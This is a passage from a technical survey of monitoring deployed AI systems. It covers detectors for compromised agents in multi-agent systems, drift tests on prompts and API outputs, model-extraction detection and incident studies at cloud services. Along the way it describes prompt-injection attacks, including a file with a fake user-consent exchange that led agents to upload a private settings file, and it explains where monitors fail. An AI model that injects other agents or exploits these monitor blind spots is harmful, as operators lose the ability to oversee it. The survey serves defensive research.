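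The evidence therefore favours text-based classifiers for detecting attacks that change what a tool receives or returns, and checking call order for agents with a fixed workflow. It does not yet justify using a graph network for either. A better test of graph networks would use attacks in which every call looks ordinary and only the path of the data is wrong, such as a private file passing through three harmless-looking tools before leaving the service. The test would compare the same classifier with and without directed links, on tasks and attack templates absent from training. Zavrak's tests also cover only single-agent sessions, in which calls mostly form a chain, while graphs of several agents can have more varied links.

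## Tests on messages between agents

When several agents share a task, a detector can also examine the messages between them. Each agent is a node, and a directed link runs from one agent to another if the first's output becomes part of the second's input. At the invented coding-agent service, the handoff from planner-1 to coder-1 is such a link. Each node carries an embedding of the agent's message, and each round of conversation produces a new graph. The links can form a chain, a tree, a star around one central agent, or a denser network.

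Researchers built most of these detectors to stop attackers who take over one agent by tampering with its instructions, memory or tools, and then use it to mislead the others. The detector scores each agent, and the system removes the links of high-scoring agents to keep false information from spreading.

### Learning from labelled attackers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a graph network on conversations in which they had planted the attackers themselves, so every agent had a label. The detector runs after each round:

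1. A text model turns each agent's messages so far into one embedding, and the messages sent over each link into another.
2. The graph network mixes each agent's embedding with those of the agents that send it messages and of the links between them.
3. A classifier gives each agent a probability of being compromised.
4. The system removes the outgoing links of every flagged agent before the next round. A flagged agent can still receive messages but can't send any.

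The main measure was the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave a wrong answer. In a star-shaped network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering general-knowledge questions, that share after three rounds was 45.8% without the defence and 7.3% with it. The detector was trained only on conversations from GPT-4o-mini, so it worked on a language model absent from its training data. It also worked in networks larger than the eight-agent groups used in training, reducing the share from 50.8% to 11.5% in a network of 65 agents.

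The defence sometimes backfired. When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the attack came through a tool, the share counted as successful attacks rose in all four network shapes that Wang and colleagues tested. In the star, it rose from 16.7% to 25.0%. The measure also includes ordinary mistakes. In a chain of GPT-4o agents solving maths problems, it was 14.2% before the agents had exchanged any messages and 10.8% after three rounds without the defence.

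Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can only limit the spread of an attack, because some agents are already compromised when it raises an alarm. It also needs labelled attackers for training.

### Comparing agents with one another

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids labels by training only on normal conversations. It adds random noise to some agents' embeddings to imitate attackers, and trains a network to place normal agents close together and noisy ones further away. In use, it scores each agent by the negative of its average similarity to all agents in the system, so the least similar agent scores highest.

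Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, object that a single embedding per message can hide the few words that reveal an attack. Their detector, XG-Guard, therefore also scores tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes:

1. A text model produces one embedding for the whole message and one for each token.
2. Graph networks mix in the messages of neighbouring agents. The detector then adds the agent's own embedding back, so that an attacker doesn't blend in with its neighbours.
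3. The detector averages the embeddings of all agents to find the "theme" of the conversation, once for messages and once for tokens.
4. The message score *m* is the distance between the agent's message and the message theme. The token score *t* is the average distance between its tokens and the token theme.
5. After rescaling both, the detector computes the final score *m* + *Ct*, where *C* is the covariance of the two scores. *C* is positive if they tend to rank the agents in the same order.
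6. The system removes all links to and from the three agents with the highest scores.

For example, an agent with *m* = 1.2 and *t* = 2.0 gets a final score of 2.4 if *C* is 0.6, but 0 if *C* is −0.6. A negative *C* corrects for cases in which the attackers' words have distorted the token theme. On tool attacks, XG-Guard had an AUROC of about 0.99. With a plain average of the two scores, its AUROC fell to about 0.48, which is worse than using whole messages alone (0.91).

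The token scores also show an operator which words contributed to an alarm. In one example, the phrase "find the personal details" scored high. Punctuation marks sometimes scored high too, because the text model mixes the meaning of nearby words into them.

### A language model as reviewer

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to review the graph instead of training a graph network. Its graph includes tools as well as agents, and each link has a timestamp. Before the system starts, a language model reads the descriptions of the agents and tools and drafts a list of "attack paths", sequences of steps that could cause harm even if each step looks harmless. Security experts then revise the list.

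While the system runs, one model checks the nodes for attempts to bypass an agent's rules and for invented tool calls. Another checks the links for injected instructions. SentinelAgent also compares the sequence of steps with the list of attack paths. If it finds a match, it repeats the node and link checks with a stricter threshold. If those checks still find nothing, a person decides.

He and colleagues demonstrated this on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system from Microsoft. In one Magentic-One case, a text file contained a claim that it could be read only by running it as a program, along with a fake exchange in which the user agreed to this. The agents ran the program, which uploaded a private settings file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the attack from the original request to the unsafe code. In the email case, the attack followed the same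 path as an ordinary automatic reply, so the detector had to rely on the content.

These cases show how the method works but don't measure its accuracy. He and colleagues report no recall, false positive rate or comparison with another detector. The attack paths were on the list beforehand, so the cases don't show whether SentinelAgent would find an attack nobody had anticipated. He and colleagues also say that the reviewing model can make mistakes and may be vulnerable to hostile text.

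### Agent detectors and general graph detectors

Pan and colleagues compared XG-Guard with three detectors designed for graphs in general. DOMINANT compresses the graph and scores how badly it can rebuild each node. PREM looks for nodes that don't match their neighbours, and TAM scores how weakly a node resembles its neighbours after removing doubtful links. The table gives the AUROC for three of the six test sets, averaged over chain, tree, star and random networks:

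| Detector | Tampered instructions | Tool attack | False memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINANT | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| PREM | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| TAM | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| BlindGuard | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| XG-Guard | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| G-Safeguard (with labels) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The general detectors did well only on some tool attacks, and were close to chance or worse on the other two attacks. Small differences in the table may mean little, because almost all the published values behind it are multiples of 1/225. That would fit a test of 15 conversations, each with three attackers and five healthy agents.

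In June 2026, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, compared the same six detectors with a new one that checks messages before the receiving agent reads them. SAIGuard adds the new message to the receiver's recorded state and uses a two-layer graph network to estimate its effect on agents up to two links away. A decoder trained on attack-free conversations then tries to reconstruct the resulting states. SAIGuard raises an alarm if the error for any agent, or for the whole system, exceeds

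threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of the attack-free errors from their own median. For errors that follow a bell curve, this is three standard deviations above the middle. SAIGuard then blocks the message or asks a healthy sender to write it again, and no agent loses its links.

The tests used eight agents, three attacks per conversation and the same four network shapes. The attacks were tampered instructions, tool attacks, poisoned memory and "hijacking", which alters a message on its way between two healthy agents. For most tasks, Shi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if at least half the agents got it right. These are the averages over all attacks and shapes:

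| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 34.6% |
| DOMINANT | 68.0% | 30.7% |
| PREM | 70.1% | 26.5% |
| TAM | 70.4% | 27.3% |
| BlindGuard | 76.1% | 20.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 79.5% | 17.4% |
| XG-Guard | 80.1% | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | 89.8% | 5.4% |

The detectors built for agents again beat the general ones. SAIGuard's lead over the other three agent detectors is harder to interpret. It is largest for poisoned memory, where attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time against SAIGuard and 39.0% to 39.8% against the others. The higher rates are close to 37.5%, the share of attackers in a group of three attackers and five healthy agents, so the measure probably includes the attackers' own answers. Cutting an attacker's links doesn't change its answers, but SAIGuard replaces the malicious text with harmless text, which turns the attacker back into a healthy agent. Much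 of the gap may therefore come from how SAIGuard responds to an alarm rather than from better detection.

Shi and colleagues give detection scores only for SAIGuard, which had 98.4% precision and 99.0% recall on poisoned memory. If three in eight messages were malicious, these scores imply a false positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 9% if only one message in 1,000 were malicious. Four of the seven people who developed SAIGuard also worked on BlindGuard, so an independent comparison would be useful.

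### How much these detectors use change over time

Most of these methods use little of the information in a dynamic graph. BlindGuard and XG-Guard score one static graph at a time by comparing the agents in it. Suppose coder-1 has written only about code for ten rounds and then asks for passwords. XG-Guard can flag this if the other agents are discussing something else, but it doesn't compare coder-1 with its own past. It would miss a change over time that left coder-1 similar to the other agents.

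G-Safeguard uses more history because its embeddings include earlier messages, but it ignores order when it combines the messages on each link. A password request followed by a file transfer would give the same link embedding as those messages in reverse order.

SAIGuard includes past interactions in each agent's state, but the layers of its graph network simulate future rounds and don't track how the agent has changed. SentinelAgent preserves the most detail about time because it records when each step happened and checks the order of steps. Unlike a Temporal Graph Network, none of these methods keeps a learned memory that it updates after every event. To detect gradual change in one agent, an operator would need to add a comparison with that agent's earlier messages.

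### The cost of cutting off a healthy agent

Pan and colleagues' tests on false memories show that removing the wrong agents can be worse than having no defence. DOMINANT had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked healthy agents as more suspicious than attackers. In the star network, attack success was 26% without any defence and 49% with DOMINANT. PREM and TAM also increased attack success in all four network shapes. Removing healthy agents leaves attackers with a larger share of the remaining conversation.

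In other tests, removing almost any agents helped. When attackers tampered with instructions in a chain of agents, DOMINANT's AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance, but using it still lowered the attack success rate from 43.0% to 26.3%. XG-Guard, with an AUROC of 0.87, lowered the rate to 21.7%. Most of the benefit apparently came from having fewer links. A fair test of a detector should therefore include a control that removes the same number of agents at random.

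Every conversation in these tests had three attackers, and XG-Guard always removed three agents. At a live service, most conversations have no attackers. If the coding-agent service used this rule with teams of eight, and one conversation in 1,000 contained an attack, the other 999 would each lose three healthy agents. The operator would have to replace the fixed number with a threshold, and these tests don't show how many false alarms a threshold would cause.

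The damage also depends on the agent's position. Cutting all the links of the fourth agent in a chain separates the first three from the rest, and cutting off the central agent in a star stops all communication. Hijacking is a particular problem because it changes only the message and leaves the sender intact. In Shi and colleagues' star network, four of the six older detectors lowered task accuracy under this attack, and XG-Guard reduced it from 85.1% to 82.5%. Asking for the message again does less damage when the alarm is false, though it can't undo a tool call that has already happened.

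Small teams with specialised roles are likely to cause more false alarms. In many of these tests, all agents answered the same question, so healthy agents wrote similar messages. At the coding-agent service, a team might have one planner, one tester and six coders. The planner's and tester's messages would be furthest from the average even when nothing was wrong. Comparing each agent with others in the same role would help, but a team may have only one planner. Very large groups are also untested. The biggest networks tested had 80 agents, while about 1,200 agents used a shared message board in an incident in July 2026.

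### When most agents change together

A detector that compares agents with one another assumes that most of them are healthy. Suppose a single number represents each message, 0 for a healthy agent and 1 for a compromised one, and the score is the distance from the average of all eight agents:

| Compromised agents | Average | Score of a healthy agent | Score of a compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
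| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 1 | none left | 0 |

With five of the eight agents compromised, the detector would flag the three healthy ones. With all eight compromised, no agent differs from the group and every score is zero. BlindGuard has the same weakness because its score is an average similarity to the group. Pan et al. and Shi et al. planted only three attackers among eight agents in their main comparisons, so those results don't cover a compromised majority.

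An attack that starts with a few agents can still spread to most of them if detection starts late. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers in one undefended star network rose from 24.7% to 74.4% in three rounds. A detector based on the group average could work in the first round but flag the wrong agents by the third.

Other causes affect every agent at once, such as a poisoned file that they all read or an update to the language model they share. Pan and colleagues warn that providers can update the model without notice, which could destabilise both the agents and the detector.

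Detecting a shared change requires a baseline from the past. SAIGuard's system-wide error uses one, because the decoder and threshold come from earlier attack-free conversations. Shi and colleagues support this approach with a small experiment, in which a tool attack on one of six agents changed no agent's state by more than 3.00% but changed the combined state by 51.78%.

The way the states combine may explain part of that contrast. Suppose two agents have states of 100 and −90, which average 5. If they change to 103 and −87.3, each has moved by 3%, but the average rises to 7.85, an increase of 57%. A large change in the combined state therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agents' behaviour has changed much.

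A harmless model update could also make SAIGuard reject normal messages and ask for new ones. The new messages would come from the same updated model, so they could be rejected too. An operator could instead average the message embeddings of all agents every hour and track the distance between that average and last month's as a time series. A jump in the distance would show that the agents' messages had changed overall, and the record of model updates could help explain why.

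## Tests on streams of model inputs and outputs

An average of embeddings, like the hourly one suggested above, can stay the same while the texts behind it change. If half of a service's users switch to beginners' questions and the other half to expert ones, the two shifts may cancel out. A two-sample test compares the whole distribution of one set of texts with that of another. Operators can run it on prompts to check whether people are using the service differently, and on responses to check whether the model has changed.

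### Comparing two windows of prompts

The operator turns each prompt into an embedding, then compares a window of new prompts with a reference window of older ones. A popular measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function *k* that gives the similarity of two embeddings, often 1 for identical ones and close to 0 for distant ones. If *x* and *x*′ are two different reference prompts, and *y* and *y*′ are two different new ones, then

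MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

Suppose 90% of reference prompts at the invented coding-agent service ask for code and 10% ask for documentation, and that the shares in the new window are 70% and 30%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the kernel be 1 for two prompts of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 between two reference prompts, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 between two new prompts, and 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 between one prompt from each window. MMD² is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If both windows had the same mix, it would be 0.

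Two windows always differ a little by chance, so the operator needs a threshold. A permutation test pools the two windows, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the MMD. If 20 of 1,000 random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.02.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried such tests on images in *Failing Loudly*. With 1,000 new images, their best MMD test detected 78% of the changes that affected every image, but only 44% of those that affected one image in ten. Running a simple test on each number in the compressed image, with a correction for the number of tests, worked about as well as MMD. They also found a clear statistical difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes lean differently. To check whether a difference is harmful, someone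 labels the new cases that look least like the old ones, and the operator measures the model's accuracy on those cases alone. The MNIST difference was harmless by this check.

A different source of prompts is hard to detect when it supplies only a small share of them. If a fraction *ρ* of the new prompts comes from that source, MMD² is *ρ*² times what it would be if all of them did. This is a hundredth of the full value for a 10% share and a four-hundredth for a 5% share. Random variation in MMD² shrinks only in inverse proportion to the window size, so detecting a share half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

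Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested MMD on prompts for language models. In model extraction, someone sends a service many queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers. Liu and colleagues mixed queries from four published extraction methods into normal prompts from public collections, in 14 combinations. To set the threshold without attack data, they compared many pairs of normal windows and took the value that 95% of the pairs stayed below. With windows of 1,500 prompts, recall was 59.0% when extraction queries made up 5% of the window, 93.7% at 10%, and 100% at 25% or more. In a test on five of the combinations with windows of 100 prompts, recall at the 10% share was 4.8%.

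The false positive rate was 0.3%, below the 5% expected from the threshold. This is probably because the score of a new window averages 20 comparisons, so it varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. If each session at the invented service began with one prompt, there would be about 667 windows and two false alarms a day. However, the normal prompts in the reference and test windows came from the same collections, so the test did not include the drift that would occur at a live service.

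Extraction queries can also get into the reference window. The signal then depends on the difference between their share of the reference window and their share of the new window. If they make up 5% of the reference, a new window that also contains 5% shows no difference, while a clean window differs as much as a 5% attack would from a clean reference. Liu and colleagues measured almost exactly this effect, with recall for 5% attacks falling from 59.7% to 0.3% and the false positive rate rising from 1.1% to 62.7%.

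Shifts in prompts can also be measured without embeddings. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model that represents the old prompts predicts the new ones. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The system compares structured summaries of prompts instead of their text and calibrates its score by permutation. The summaries contain some information about user satisfaction, so a shift in them may be more relevant than a shift in wording.

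### An account's history of queries

Extraction queries often look ordinary one at a time. When Liu and colleagues scored them individually, one text anomaly detector had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance, and another reached 0.70. Extraction detectors therefore usually examine many queries together.

An early example is *PRADA* (2018), which looks for extraction attacks on image classifiers. For each query from an account, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query. It applies the Shapiro-Wilk test to check how closely these distances follow a bell curve. If an attacker alternates between new photographs and slightly altered copies of old ones, the copies might lie at a distance of about 1 from an earlier query and the new photographs at about 10, which gives two peaks instead of one. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works well on attacks that mix original and synthetic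 images in this way, but is insensitive to several later extraction methods.

PRADA failed when Liu and colleagues applied it to text without changing its rules. It raised alarms for 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers. SEAT, a detector that looks for pairs of similar images in an account's history, flagged 14.3% of normal users and 15.0% of attackers. One difficulty is that text queries for extraction can deviate from normal traffic in either direction. Liu and colleagues therefore adapted the older methods to flag windows with unusually high or unusually low scores, and compared them with MMD:

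| Detector | False positive rate | Recall, 5% extraction | Recall, 10% extraction | Recall, all extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt lies from the centre of normal traffic, relative to the usual spread. It catches more of the most diluted attacks than MMD does, but at the invented service it would raise about 95 false alarms a day, compared with two for MMD. Lowering MMD's threshold would narrow the gap in recall. On five of the combinations, lowering it from the 95th percentile to the 90th raised MMD's recall at the 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, with a false positive rate of 1.6%.

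An alarm for a mixed window doesn't identify the account responsible, so the operator would then have to test accounts separately. For windows made up entirely of extraction queries, recall stayed close to 100% even with only 100 prompts. But the normal windows in these tests were samples of general traffic, while a real customer often has a narrow purpose. A test this sensitive would probably flag a hospital that asks only medical questions, because its prompts would look very different from the service's overall traffic.

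*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of accounts. The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic but not its purpose, so a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks like someone copying it. Coordination in normal traffic also doubled between two periods of the same log, so a threshold from the first period might not suit the second. If extraction queries have the same distribution as ordinary ones, no monitor that sees only queries can tell them apart. Adaptive attackers have also weakened detectors of this kind. The paper still recommends query monitoring as a partial defense.

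### Comparing responses with a reference model

The same statistic can check whether an API, the interface through which other programs call a model, serves the advertised model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent identical prompts to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, then computed the MMD between the two sets of completions. Their kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If each word is a token, "the build has failed" and "the build has finished" match in the first three positions, so *k* = 3.

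With 25 prompts, 10 completions per prompt from each source and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the test had a median power (probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The alterations tested included watermarks in the text and quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from full to half precision. It could detect fine-tuning on programming data even when the prompts were Wikipedia passages, so an auditor does not need to guess which topic the change affected.

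In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model at one of nine providers. They flagged 11 for differing from the weights Meta had published. Such a difference doesn't always mean worse answers. On a programming test, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider received the results before publication.

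Later audits reduce the number of paid requests or make better use of the reference model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs one completion per prompt from the API. The auditor ranks that completion against many, typically 100, from a local copy. As with conformal p-values, every rank should be equally likely if both models are the same. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check, where the API and the trusted copy share a random seed, the number that determines their random choices. Their outputs should then be nearly identical, but the auditor has to know the seed.

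*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for model substitution that allows for differences in how honest providers run the same model. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints tested and detected cases in which a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests. Detection took a few hundred requests, which cost less than a dollar, and a few minutes on a graphics processor.

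### Hourly checks with a single token

Even an audit that costs less than a dollar becomes expensive if an operator repeats it every hour for hundreds of endpoints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, which reveal far more than the token itself. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request together with others. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and computes

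*S* = average over tokens of |*ā*₁ − *ā*₂|,

where *ā*₁ and *ā*₂ are a token's averages in the two periods. If one token moves from −0.5 to −0.6 and another from −1.2 to −1.0, *S* is (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement. They look for "border" prompts, for which two tokens are almost tied as the likeliest reply. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is

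*p*₁/*p*₂ = exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*),

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the model's scores for the tokens and *T* is the temperature, a setting for randomness. Suppose an update moves a tied pair apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the ratio becomes 1.01, which is practically impossible to notice. At 0.001, it is about 22,000 to 1, so one of the replies disappears. To find such prompts, Chauvin and colleagues send random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one reply. At least one existed for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

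Three replies to one border prompt are still weak evidence, because an unchanged model gives the same reply three times in a row 25% of the time if two tokens are evenly tied. The method therefore averages over five prompts. In live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the replies matched the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four days.

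The single-token costs in this table assume hourly checks at the price of GPT-4.1:

| Method | Requests per check | Cost per check | Findings at live endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 200–250 | under $1 | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 new one, added to a window of 24 | about $0.000016 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in over four months |
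| Border prompts | 15 | about $0.00025 | changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days |

Both single-token methods had an AUROC of about 0.9 on TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. Model Equality Testing reached only 0.67 there in the 2025 comparison. The group that developed the cheaper single-token methods also built the benchmark, and deliberately chose small changes, some of them a single step of fine-tuning, which few customers would notice in the answers.

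The live findings are harder to judge because providers rarely confirm a change. Chauvin and colleagues contacted several providers about the log-probability results, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Together AI's public changelog corroborates one of the eight changes found with border prompts, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model. The share of false alarms among the other seven is unknown. Repeated testing also invalidates ordinary p-values. For log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues instead used a cautious rule that raised an alarm only at 12 standard deviations above the recent mean. This rule compares neighbouring 24-hour windows, so it could miss a gradual change.

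### Different users, a changed model or a serving fault

Suppose the refusal rate at the invented service rises from about 2% to 3%. Users may be asking different questions. If the model refuses 20% of security questions and 1% of all others, and security questions grow from 5% to 10% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.95% to 2.9% with no change in the model. The company may instead have updated the model or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation), or the serving layer may have a fault, such as a router that sends requests to a misconfigured machine.

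A fixed set of test prompts separates the first cause from the other two. The company sends the same prompts through the same route as customer requests, with the same settings, every hour. Customers can't affect this series, so if live refusals rise while refusals on the test set stay level, the mix of requests has probably changed. If both rise, the cause is in the model or the serving layer. An MMD test on live prompts adds a further check:

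| Cause | Live prompts | Answers to the test prompts | Live answers compared with a trusted copy of the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different users | change | stay the same | agree |
| Changed model | stay the same | change | agree |
| Serving fault | stay the same | change, perhaps only on some machines | differ |

The last column distinguishes a changed model from a serving fault. The company runs a copy of the intended weights and system prompt on a machine it trusts, then sends the test prompts to both this copy and the deployed system. The two should give the same new answers after a deliberate update, but if there is a serving fault, only the trusted copy answers correctly. An outside customer usually has no such copy, and log-probability tracking can't distinguish the two causes either. More than one cause can be present at once, since a new model may attract new users.

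Several tools already use fixed prompts. *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (2025) offers a set of 52 questions to repeat hourly or daily. *PRISM* (2026), a system for customer-service chatbots, repeats its full test suite every day to try to catch changed behaviour within 24 hours. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests whether a system prompt has changed. It asks the same questions many times and uses a permutation test to compare the average embeddings of earlier and later answers.

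An operator also needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the same version of a model gave different answers to the same prompt 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. With 500 test prompts, that would mean 14 to 35 changed answers in a service that is working normally. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation by repeating each prompt 20 or 30 times on two models, at two temperatures. An operator could do the same before setting a threshold.

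A model's behaviour can change even when its name does not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated a test in June and August on a Claude model whose provider says it does not update the weights or configuration behind a model name. One component of the measured bias halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. A single overall score could have hidden this change, so an operator should track several properties of the answers, such as refusals, length and accuracy.

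Small test sets can easily miss a fault that affects only some requests. If a fault spoils 2% of answers, a run of 52 questions has a 35% chance of missing it. Even if the fault spoils one answer, that is hard to tell from normal variation, because a healthy model with 2.8% disagreement would change one or two anyway. Sending 500 prompts every hour gives 12,000 answers a day. About 336 would change in normal operation, and the fault would add roughly 240 more, far beyond random variation if the answers are independent.

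## Studies of AI services in operation and surveys of their operators

Incident records from live services list faults that happened in operation, including any that fixed test prompts missed because the operator did not think to test for them. The records often show whether a monitor or a person noticed a fault first.

### Who noticed first at Microsoft

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, searched Microsoft's incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. They found hundreds of thousands of incidents related to services such as Azure OpenAI, but could not publish the exact number because of company policy. For comparison, they took an equal number from other Microsoft cloud services.

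| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents reported by monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| Share of incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigation (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

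People had to report a much larger share of the incidents at the AI services. Chen and colleagues partly attribute this to the services' immaturity, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Many of the services' monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service.

One of these monitors opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. How well such a rule works depends on traffic volume. At an endpoint with 20 requests an hour, a single failure exceeds the limit. The invented coding-agent service makes 1.25 million tool calls an hour, so 50,000 of them could fail in that time without triggering an alarm.

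A limit on failed calls also can't detect a wrong answer that the service returns as a success. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail. Most of these involved poor responses, and the rest involved content filters that let harmful text through or blocked legitimate text. Users often reported such incidents. A faulty GPU can also cause invalid output by making a model produce gibberish.

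Incidents at the AI services took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate (bring under control, even if a permanent fix came later). Engineers mitigated incidents faster when a monitor reported them than when a person did, but this doesn't prove that the monitors saved the time. The monitors' reports often included a link to a troubleshooting guide, and the faults the monitors found may have been simpler.

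### What the incident shares can measure

The 11.0% that Chen and colleagues call a "false alarm rate" is the share of monitor-reported incidents that were false, so the monitors' precision was 89%. Their false positive rate can't be calculated from the study because it doesn't give the number of checks made on a healthy service.

A precision of 89% is far above the 8% or less calculated earlier for detectors of attacks on agents, at a base rate of one session in 1,000. The difference is plausible because a healthy service rarely has a sustained jump in failed calls, while many attacks resemble normal sessions. But the figure includes only alarms that became incidents, and it depends on engineers marking false alarms as false. It also includes incidents that ended on their own as real, and these made up 19.7% of the high-severity incidents studied in detail.

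Excluding false alarms, monitors were the first to report about 61% of incidents at the AI services and 86% at the others. These shares can overstate the monitors' recall, because the database omits faults that nobody noticed. Suppose a service has 100 faults, of which monitors report 60, people report 20 and nobody notices the last 20. Monitors would account for 75% of the recorded incidents, although their recall was only 60%. If people then stopped reporting problems, the monitors' share would rise to 100% without any improvement in the monitors. The share can also understate recall, since a monitor may detect a fault shortly after a customer has reported it.

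### Language-model serving in 2025

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models, mainly language models, for customers. In 115 of them (74%), an automated check raised an alarm before any customer reported the problem. The earlier study found 61.7%, but the difference doesn't show that monitoring improved, because the earlier figure covers incidents of every severity and includes many services that were not yet generally available.

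Ranganathan and colleagues list all 156 incidents under an HTTP error code, the number that a web server returns when a request fails. Their data therefore include no incident in which every request succeeded but the answers were wrong. Such faults may have gone unnoticed, received a lower severity rating or gone to another team. The 74% automatic detection rate therefore covers only the failures that conventional monitors should find most easily, and automatic detection still missed about a quarter of them.

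Some of the gaps came from missing measurements, overly permissive limits and endpoints with little traffic. Where a monitor reads the data also matters. In one case, long requests timed out at the front of the system, so the customer received an error, but the back end later finished them and returned a success code. A monitor that read only the back end's codes would have missed the fault.

Ranganathan and colleagues recommend adaptive thresholds or anomaly detection for endpoints with little traffic, but they don't report how well these work. A better algorithm can't fully make up for the lack of data. Suppose an endpoint receives 20 requests an hour and normally fails 1% of them, and a fault raises this to 10%. An alarm triggered by two failures in an hour would catch the fault in about 61% of hours. It would also give a false alarm about once every two and a half days, or about 40 times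 a day across 100 such endpoints. Sending extra test requests to these endpoints would help more than improving the algorithm.

In 75 of the 156 incidents (48%), engineers only monitored the problem, because the fault was temporary or the system recovered on its own. These incidents still took staff time. An operator who measures precision should therefore decide whether to count an alarm as true whenever there is a real fault or only when the fault requires action, since the two definitions could give very different results.

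Repairs could also take much longer than detection. A quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, counted from the start of the fault, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49 hours. An alarm ten minutes earlier would shorten a 32-hour outage by about 0.5%, but it could matter much more for data theft, which may be over within minutes.

### Comparing a machine with its peers

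*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that ByteDance had run for over a year to find faulty machines. The detector monitors the training of large models, not a public service. Training divides the work so evenly that healthy machines have similar measurements from second to second. A single faulty machine can stop the whole job.

Comparing machines with one another avoids the need for a fixed baseline, which would be hard to set because normal values differ between jobs. A GPU temperature of 70 °C, for example, is normal at a high clock speed but abnormal at a lower one. Minder works as follows:

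1. About every 8 minutes, it collects the last 15 minutes of measurements, one per second, from every machine in the job.
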